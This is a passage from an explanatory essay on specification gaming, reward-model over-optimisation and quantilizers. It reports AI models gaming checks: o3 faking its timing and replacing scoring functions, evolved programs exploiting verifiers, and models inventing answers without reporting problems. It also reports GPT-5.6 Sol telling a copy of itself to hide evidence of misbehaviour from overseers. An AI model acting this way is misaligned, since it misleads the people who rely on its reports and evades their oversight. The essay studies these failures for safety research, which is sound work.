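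Another repair is to calculate exactly. For one problem the team wrote both a fast verifier with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which let invalid solutions through, and a slower one with exact fractions. For the object in the 3D corridor, standard geometry software built up errors they couldn't control, so they wrote a check that counted only the parts of the object that certainly stayed inside. The table therefore lists the volume as "at least 1.81", though the team estimates it at 1.84.

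Sampling does no harm when it can only make the score too low. Schmeisser's conjecture says that certain points are never more than a distance of 1 from the nearest critical point of a polynomial, so a single such point farther away than that would refute it. Because the verifier checked only some of the points, it might have missed a counterexample, but any it found would still be valid.

The clearest example of a repair involves networks. A network's edge density is the fraction of possible pairs that are linked, and its triangle density is the fraction of possible triples in which all three pairs are linked. Mathematicians already knew the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover the curve of these minimums. Each program supplied 100 networks. The verifier plotted each network as a point by its two densities,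 joined the points with straight lines, and gave better scores for a smaller area under the lines. AlphaEvolve soon reached a smaller area than the true curve has under it.

The true curve bulges upwards in places. A network with half of its pairs linked needs no triangles, and one with two-thirds linked needs a triangle density of at least 2/9. At an edge density of 0.6, the straight line between these two points has a height of 0.133, but the true minimum is about 0.142. If the score joined a program's points with straight lines, the program could get credit for area below the true curve, which no network can reach, by placing points only at the ends of the bulges.

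The new verifier filled the gaps using only limits the team could prove. Removing links never adds triangles, and adding links raises the triangle density by at most three times the rise in edge density, so each network sets an upper limit on the curve to its left and to its right. With only the two points above, the limit at 0.6 is 0.222, and a program can lower it only by supplying a suitable network. Changing only the score was enough for the search to converge on the correct curve. The team noticed the original fault because they knew the answer. Otherwise, they might have mistaken an area slightly below the true one for a discovery.

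A verifier is especially easy to exploit when it includes a language model. In one game, AlphaEvolve's programs earned rewards for identifying a hidden function, and could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had been given the function. The team told the model never to reveal it, but AlphaEvolve evolved programs whose questions sometimes produced a reply containing the formula, such as a remark on whether $1/(x+6)$ is periodic. Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" stopped the leak, but the model still got many answers wrong.

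Even an exact verifier can measure something slightly different from what the user wants to know. One problem was to find how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have, modulo a prime, as the prime grows without limit. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the best known growth rate. The counts were right, but the team concluded that the advantage came from the sets' small size and would vanish for larger primes. In the tiling problem, the verifier tested only grids whose side is a perfect square. The winning program was optimal on all of those but unreliable on other sizes.

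A surprising answer is worth having when the verifier checks exactly what the user cares about. A user can confirm that the 112 grid points contain no isosceles triangle without understanding how a program found them. When the verifier has a loophole, a surprising answer usually exploits it. The team learned nothing about their problem from the irregular functions, however high those functions scored.

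### Earlier surprises from digital evolution

Researchers had been running into such loopholes for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects accounts from people who worked with evolutionary search. In the 1990s Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but some became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. An automatic program repairer tested programs by comparing their output with a file of correct answers. It produced a version that passed by deleting the file and outputting nothing. Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment to remove those that copied themselves too fast, but they evolved to stop copying themselves there. Other accounts describe unexpected solutions that really worked.

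### Two uses in 2026

Bérczi's other study addressed an unsolved problem in algebraic geometry. Mathematicians smooth out the bad points of a shape, such as places where it crosses itself, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which measures how bad a point is and can't keep falling forever. If every blow-up lowers the ranking, the process must stop. Such functions exist over ordinary number systems, but nobody has found a general one in positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0.

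Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, used AlphaEvolve to look for a ranking function in a simplified setting, and allowed the ranking to stall or rise for a limited time. In the first few runs, the evolved functions exploited the simulator's count of exceptional divisors, the extra pieces that blow-ups create. This count grows as the run proceeds, so a function that subtracts it from a large number falls steadily even if the point never improves. Bérczi fixed this by giving the functions only a fixed list of measurements of the current state, with no access to the run's history, and by checking that identical inputs gave identical outputs.

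A later function had no violations on a benchmark of 71 singularities. Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it, extended the benchmark to 100 deliberately difficult cases, and evolved a new function that had no violations. The new function supports a conjecture rather than a theorem, because the benchmark is also a set of sample points and a ranking function has to work for every singularity of the relevant kind. Bérczi reports that some perfect scores in the project came from weak tests or faulty scoring, and that most of the work went into improving the tests and scoring. In his combinatorics experiments, he also ran each program on several randomly relabelled copies of each problem and used its worst or nearly worst score, so that a program couldn't raise its score by exploiting arbitrary labels.

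In the second case, noise distorted the score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The weighted error on separate test data fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the final one, closing about half the gap to the best performance the team thought possible. The improvement was probably real, since the new design beat the old one in more than 96% of resampled comparisons. A probe the team designed themselves did about as well.

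The gain on test data was still smaller than the gain on the search score. Training a probe starts from random numbers, and some starting points give better results by chance. Suppose all 2,500 designs were equally good and each measured error was off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The best-looking design would then seem about 0.7 points better than average, and this advantage would disappear in a new test. This is regressional Goodhart's law. Kramár and colleagues reduced the noise by training each design from several starting points. Using four would halve the false advantage in this example.

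The search score also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's defences. The final design missed 11.3% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, up from 2.4% for the starting design. On a different set of disguised attacks, it missed 27.6%, down from 43.4%. Performance on something left out of the score can therefore improve or worsen, and the team couldn't tell from the score which would happen.

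They recommend starting with a small run, comparing the search score with measures the system isn't optimising, and fixing whatever explains any difference before starting a larger run. In another use of AlphaEvolve, a check like this found a verifier that counted missing responses as successes, and they changed the verifier to count them as failures.

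## Language models trained on rewards: what over-optimisation looks like

A short program can check that 593 balls touch a central one, but not that an explanation is clear or a summary is fair. People can often judge these qualities, but not quickly enough to rate every answer a language model produces in training. Developers therefore train a reward model on people's judgements and use its scores as the objective.

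### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The data usually consist of comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and picks the better one. The reward model, a language model with an extra output, gives each answer a single number $r$. To connect these numbers to the labeller's choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe as standard. In its simplest form, it says

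$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the same chances as rewards of 102 and 101. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

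There are two common ways to optimise against the finished reward model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest, with no change to the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

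A reward model can learn preferences that nobody intended. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI where a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used their answers to fine-tune new models, which made the habit stronger. This preference was easy to spot, but a slight preference for confident-sounding answers would be much harder to notice.

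### A larger model in place of the labellers

Human ratings of the answers at every stage would show how far optimisation against a reward model can go before it does harm, but collecting them is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

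One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado, "a swirling cloud of swirling air", with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole and scored well on both. Scores on single questions are erratic, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score rises and then falls.

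Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is simply $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If the starting model's average gold score is 0, the two curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

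Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later harm. Both depend on the reward model and the method, and they come from fitting data, not from a theory. But the researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 and about 1,400 answers.

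| Answers sampled | Divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the harm after the peak is mild. It would take about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. So with these values, over-optimisation by best-of-$n$ would mostly waste computation.

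Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a height of $\beta d$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at a divergence of about 20 and a gold score of 1.8. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. A divergence limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

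### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. The language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues had thought a larger model might exploit the proxy sooner.

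Penalising divergence, the usual precaution, brought no measurable benefit beyond that of stopping early. At a given divergence, a run with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no better gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the settings of their training algorithm.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what might happen if developers collected fresh comparisons and trained a new reward model $k$ times during optimisation. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. In the example above, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a score of 1.8. That gain seems implausibly large, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

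Independent normal errors in the reward model would slow the gold score's rise but not make it fall. Gao and colleagues think the decline is mainly extremal, meaning that the optimised answers become unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so its predictions stop being reliable.

The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and even human labellers can prefer an answer that only looks right. In an earlier experiment the paper mentions, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to make it look as though it was grasping a ball. The gold-model experiments can't detect such errors, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition. The experiments also used language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution against extrapolating to stronger ones.

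### How later work has changed the picture

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for long answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

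Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They assume that gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. After $M$ comparisons, no policy with a divergence of at most $K$ can improve the average gold reward by more than

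$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies because a policy close to the original can't favour better answers very strongly. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data contain no information about how good the rest are. So at most, the policy can pick the highest of about $2pM$ draws from a normal distribution, and the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws.

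For example, if one answer in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, 300,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 6.4. Optimising harder against the reward model requires far more data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the supported divergence to 8.7 and the maximum gain by only 17%.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. This score rose roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The data clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they don't separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ as clearly. For the smallest proxy the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fit slightly better. The experiments used no human labels, and they reweighted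 or selected existing answers without training a policy.

The theorem explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it then falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the data, so more optimisation never lowers the expected gold reward. But a real reward model can give confident but wrong scores to answers unlike those in its training data.

The gold score doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score it gives is wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also lists other patterns, including ones where the gold score falls immediately or falls and then improves.

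*Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have found something close to an immediate decline in a model trained for legal reasoning:

| Training step | Divergence | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The accuracies are for only 84 questions, but accuracy also fell in a larger test. Of its 320 questions, the model answered 141 correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and only 4 incorrectly before and correctly afterwards. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy fell even though the divergence was tiny compared with the 6 to 10 in the best-of-$n$ experiments, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the true score is still rising.

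*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls over-optimisation "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes. That is fair about how often it occurs, but the legal model suggests that it can begin much sooner than the classic curve implies. It may also be more common than published results indicate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that are language models giving verdicts, and plotted complete training runs under eight conditions. The runs show early gains and late reversals that don't appear in summaries of each run's best checkpoint. Each curve comes from a single run, so the exact turning points may be partly due to chance.

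### When a program does the scoring

For coding and mathematics, developers can often score a model's output with a program, such as one that runs a set of tests. Such a program has no learned preference for goblins, but it can have loopholes, as AlphaEvolve's verifiers did. A language model that can read and edit files has more ways to exploit loopholes, since it may be able to access the scoring program itself.

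METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes over-optimisation in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR is an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

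METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

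Older examples of specification gaming involved systems with no idea what their designers wanted. Such ignorance doesn't explain o3's behaviour well. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its actions were acceptable.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. According to METR's figures, as reproduced by MIRI, o3 planned to cheat on one task in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, and in 19 of 20 when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended. The difference of three runs could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

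METR knows of only one case in which a person taking these tests cheated in a similar way, although people were paid more for higher scores. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

### What training contributes

METR's observations don't show whether training causes the cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They wrote eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users wouldn't want. For example:

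- In a coding task, one of the tests expects a wrong answer. The model games the specification if its program passes every test, including that one, when it could have declined to submit anything.
- In a data-entry task, one of the instruction files is empty. The model games the specification by inventing an answer in the right format without reporting the problem.
- In a customer-service task, the model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance. It games the specification by leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.

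Every leading model tested, most of them from 2025, gamed the specification at least sometimes in more than half of the settings. Grok 4 did so the most and two Claude models the least.

They then compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the first model with reinforcement learning to produce the second. The second model gamed the specification more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already been trained on examples of other models' reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The larger rise in coding fits the idea that training causes the gaming, since these models had been trained on many coding problems.

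Part of the increase in cheating may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to get far in the harder settings and so had less opportunity to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the models had learned to cheat during training or had only learned a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

Increasing the models' reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed the specification more overall with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed it less with high effort in at least one setting.

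Instructions worked better here than in METR's test. When the prompt forbade the specific exploit, the exploit rate fell almost to zero in a sales task, though it fell less in the coding tasks. A plausible reason is that these prompts named the exploit, while METR asked o3 only in general terms not to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that a real user wouldn't know every possible exploit beforehand. The programmers in Arbital's story had the same problem, since they could only penalise the drugs they had thought of.

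### Three estimates for one model

Cheating also makes it difficult to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, roughly the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate depended on how METR counted those runs:

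| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The first treatment is METR's standard method, but it may be too harsh, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks.

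A benchmark score is a proxy for ability, just as a reward is a proxy for good work, and the more a model exploits scorers, the less accurately its scores measure its ability. Developers can train a model against cheating by having a second model monitor it and penalising any cheating the monitor catches. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, much as the Outcome Pump favours whatever a penalty covers worst. METR prefers to use the monitor to find loopholes and then repair the scorer, as AlphaEvolve's users did.

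### Whether a trained model aims at reward

It is tempting to explain all this by saying that the models want reward. Alex Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorems, argued against this kind of explanation before most of the evidence existed. His essay concerns policy gradient methods, a family that includes the algorithm Gao and colleagues used. A basic version changes the weights $\theta$ after an output $y$ with reward $r$ as follows:

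$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of the output $y$, $\eta$ is a small step size and $b$ is a typical reward. The update makes the output more likely if its reward is above $b$ and less likely if it is below. The reward sets the size and direction of the change, but the model need not observe or represent it.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that training won't usually produce one. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, and presses a button to reward it each time it succeeds. The presses strengthen whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. When the robot later becomes clever enough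 to understand the button, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about it. The robot might even avoid the button, since pressing it would change the robot into one that no longer tidied up.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, such as the red colour of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their main aim. He therefore thinks that developers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead consider what habits of thought each reward will strengthen.

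This differs from Maier and colleagues' argument that no trained model fully satisfies its objective. A model could get nearly the highest possible reward without aiming at reward, or aim at reward and get little of it.

Paul Christiano objected in the comments that choosing whatever will probably lead to reward tends to outperform trying to do the task, so training should favour that policy over time. Turner's argument requires the agent to adopt the task as its aim first and then avoid experiences that would change that aim. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, thought this could happen if reward and task matched closely in the early examples. Christiano thought that, in practice, they would have to match perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added that with human feedback, an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highly. If he is right, training encourages reward-seeking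 in almost every episode, not only in the rare one where the agent could reach the button.

Reward models and test suites rarely match the task perfectly, so on this point recent language models are closer to Christiano's case than to Turner's robot. Turner also said he had not yet analysed models that start from a pretrained language model. The pretraining data for such a model probably includes a great deal of text about graders and rewards, so reward training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start.

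Some direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason, without special prompting, about what the grader will reward. In one example it quotes, a model considers what to answer in order to "maximize final reward". The model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so it's unclear which of them, if any, it is aiming at. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them.

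Cheating is weaker evidence than it looks that a model wants a high score. As METR notes, a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation. Cheating there is a sign that cheating was rewarded in similar situations during training. A model with a strong habit of looking for the answer key would behave the same way as one that wanted a high score, and Turner's theory predicts habits. The most informative results from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues are probably those from the multiple-choice settings, where the prompt specifies which wrong answer the grader will reward and some models choose it. These models are responding to a stated fact about the grader, although they may also be reading that fact as an instruction.

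Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval from one that pursues the intended task, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Apollo therefore trains models further on invented documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model's behaviour follows the new belief, it was at least partly aiming at the grader's approval. It might value that approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid modification, and OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks.

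Turner seems right that selection for reward doesn't by itself produce a desire for reward. His stronger conclusion, that reward is unlikely to become a model's primary aim, looks less secure for language models than it did in 2022. Neither conclusion affects the gold-model curves, because the gold score falls even with best-of-$n$ sampling, which doesn't train the model and so can't give it a desire for reward.

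A separate argument against maximisers is that people select which systems survive. While people can still switch AI systems off, they will switch off any that do serious and visible damage, and developers will copy the ones that behave. Small-scale cheating may go unnoticed and persist. A failed attempt to seize power, however, gains nothing and ends that line of development. Trial and error should then produce systems that cut corners but don't pursue a single goal whatever the consequences. The argument depends on AI improving gradually, on world takeover being hard, and on people punishing the damage. The last assumption might not hold for a government training a weapon or a company whose profits are rising.

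Recent evidence fits the prediction of small-scale cheating. But people can select only against cheating they detect, so this selection also favours models that hide it. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

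## Quantilizers and target-seeking agents: designs that do not maximise

Repairing a reward model or a test suite improves the objective, but the optimiser still looks for the highest score. Designers can also leave the objective alone and change how the system uses it. One such design is Simon's satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough. This is fairly harmless for the courier's 1,024 routes, because every option is a drive around town. A more capable system has stranger options, and a satisficer could accept an extreme plan because it is also good enough.

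### Why a threshold is not enough

In the cauldron example, flooding the room met the satisficer's threshold just as filling the cauldron properly did. Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that a satisficer that can modify itself could probably also meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a maximiser expects at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same position, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. It may also be simpler for a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximiser than to work out a complicated plan.

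A commenter named BruceyB described a case where a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, and she is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as one. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer which chose whole strategies in advance could plan to refuse the 9, which is also what a maximiser would do in this game.

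Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless they have very well-programmed rules against dangerous behaviour. That seems too strong, since a satisficer whose ordinary plans already reach the threshold has no reason to prefer a drastic one, though it has no reason to avoid one either. One commenter pointed out that a satisficing agent isn't well defined until someone specifies what it does when several options satisfy its goal.

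### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule for that choice, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer needs a base distribution $D$ over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by the objective and samples from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. An action in that fraction has probability

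$$Q(a) = \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

and every lower-ranked action has probability zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets whatever probability is left over.) With $q = 1$ the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions that the base distribution sometimes takes.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. Let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

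$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

So the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what the base distribution would cause. If people acting normally cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes it at most one time in ten thousand.

A quantilizer can limit a harm that nobody has identified. Suppose the firm's drivers use the lane beside the school on one trip in 200, and those trips are the quickest of all. A maximiser would use the lane on every trip. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the quickest tenth of the drivers' trips, so it uses the lane on one trip in 20, although the firm never mentioned the lane. With $q = 0.005$ it would use the lane every time, like the maximiser.

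Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score with the same protection. If a rule made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, that action might be the only harmful one, and the bound would fail. A rule that keeps the bound for every possible harm must therefore keep each action within this cap, and it scores highest by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, because the idea of staying close to a safe policy is common.

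The quantilizer also answers part of Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser is often a good way to satisfice, but MIRI points out that it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would hardly ever hand a decision to a maximiser, the cap means the quantilizer will hardly ever do so either. *Embedded Agency* notes, however, that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points seem right, but the first depends on the base distribution. One based on software engineers might include delegation to maximisers quite often, since writing optimisers is part of their job.

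### The best of n samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling gives similar protection. The chosen answer can be disastrous only if at least one of the $n$ sampled answers is. If each is disastrous with probability $p$, the chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most $np$. For the best of 100 answers and a base risk of one in a million, this limit is again one in ten thousand.

The same reasoning applies more generally when the user draws $N$ answers and picks at random from the best $k$. An answer with base probability $D(a)$ appears $N D(a)$ times on average, and each appearance has at most a $1/k$ chance of being picked, so the probability of picking that answer is at most $(N/k)\,D(a)$. Picking at random from the best 100 of 10,000 answers therefore has the same factor of 100 as taking the best of 100, and it comes much closer to a true quantilizer.

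That extra sampling improves the score. The best of 100 answers falls outside the top 1% of the base distribution about 37% of the time. On average it ranks about 1% from the top, compared with 0.5% for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

Sampling is practical when $1/q$ is in the hundreds or thousands. For $q$ of one in a trillion, the user would need a system that searches for good answers directly, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem. (A different proposal is to restrict the answers of an untrusted optimiser at random, which leaves it less control over what people receive.)

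### What a limit on divergence allows

The usual penalty on KL divergence from the base model restrains an average over outputs, while a quantilizer caps the increase in each output's probability. The difference is large for rare disasters. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could cause a one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time and otherwise behave like the base model.

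Whether training finds that policy depends on the scores. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best-scoring policy multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$, where $U$ is the output's score. An output that was a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its score is $13.8\beta$ higher. A flaw in the reward model that gives a bad output a high enough score can therefore make that output likely, however rare it was before training.

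KL divergence has one strength as a safety measure, which is that a policy with finite divergence from the base model can never produce an output to which the base model gives zero probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, contrast this with total variation distance, which limits only how much probability the agent can move. The agent then moves as much as it is allowed to the actions with the highest reward, even if the trusted policy would never take them. They also argue that the strength of KL divergence depends on a base model that nobody has.

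### A base model only predicts what people would do

Developers can't directly measure how far an agent diverges from trusted people, so they train a model to predict those people and measure the agent's divergence from the model. Suppose a trusted driver would never use the lane, but the model, trained on limited data, gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that copied the model exactly would have zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the driver.

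Cohen and colleagues show how far an agent can exploit this. Their base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people choose their actions and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any of these hypotheses can be amended so that, once an event $E$ has happened, people do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward. Until $E$ happens, both versions predict the data equally well, so no evidence can separate them. (Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works for the same reason.) If the amendment adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the amended hypothesis has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.

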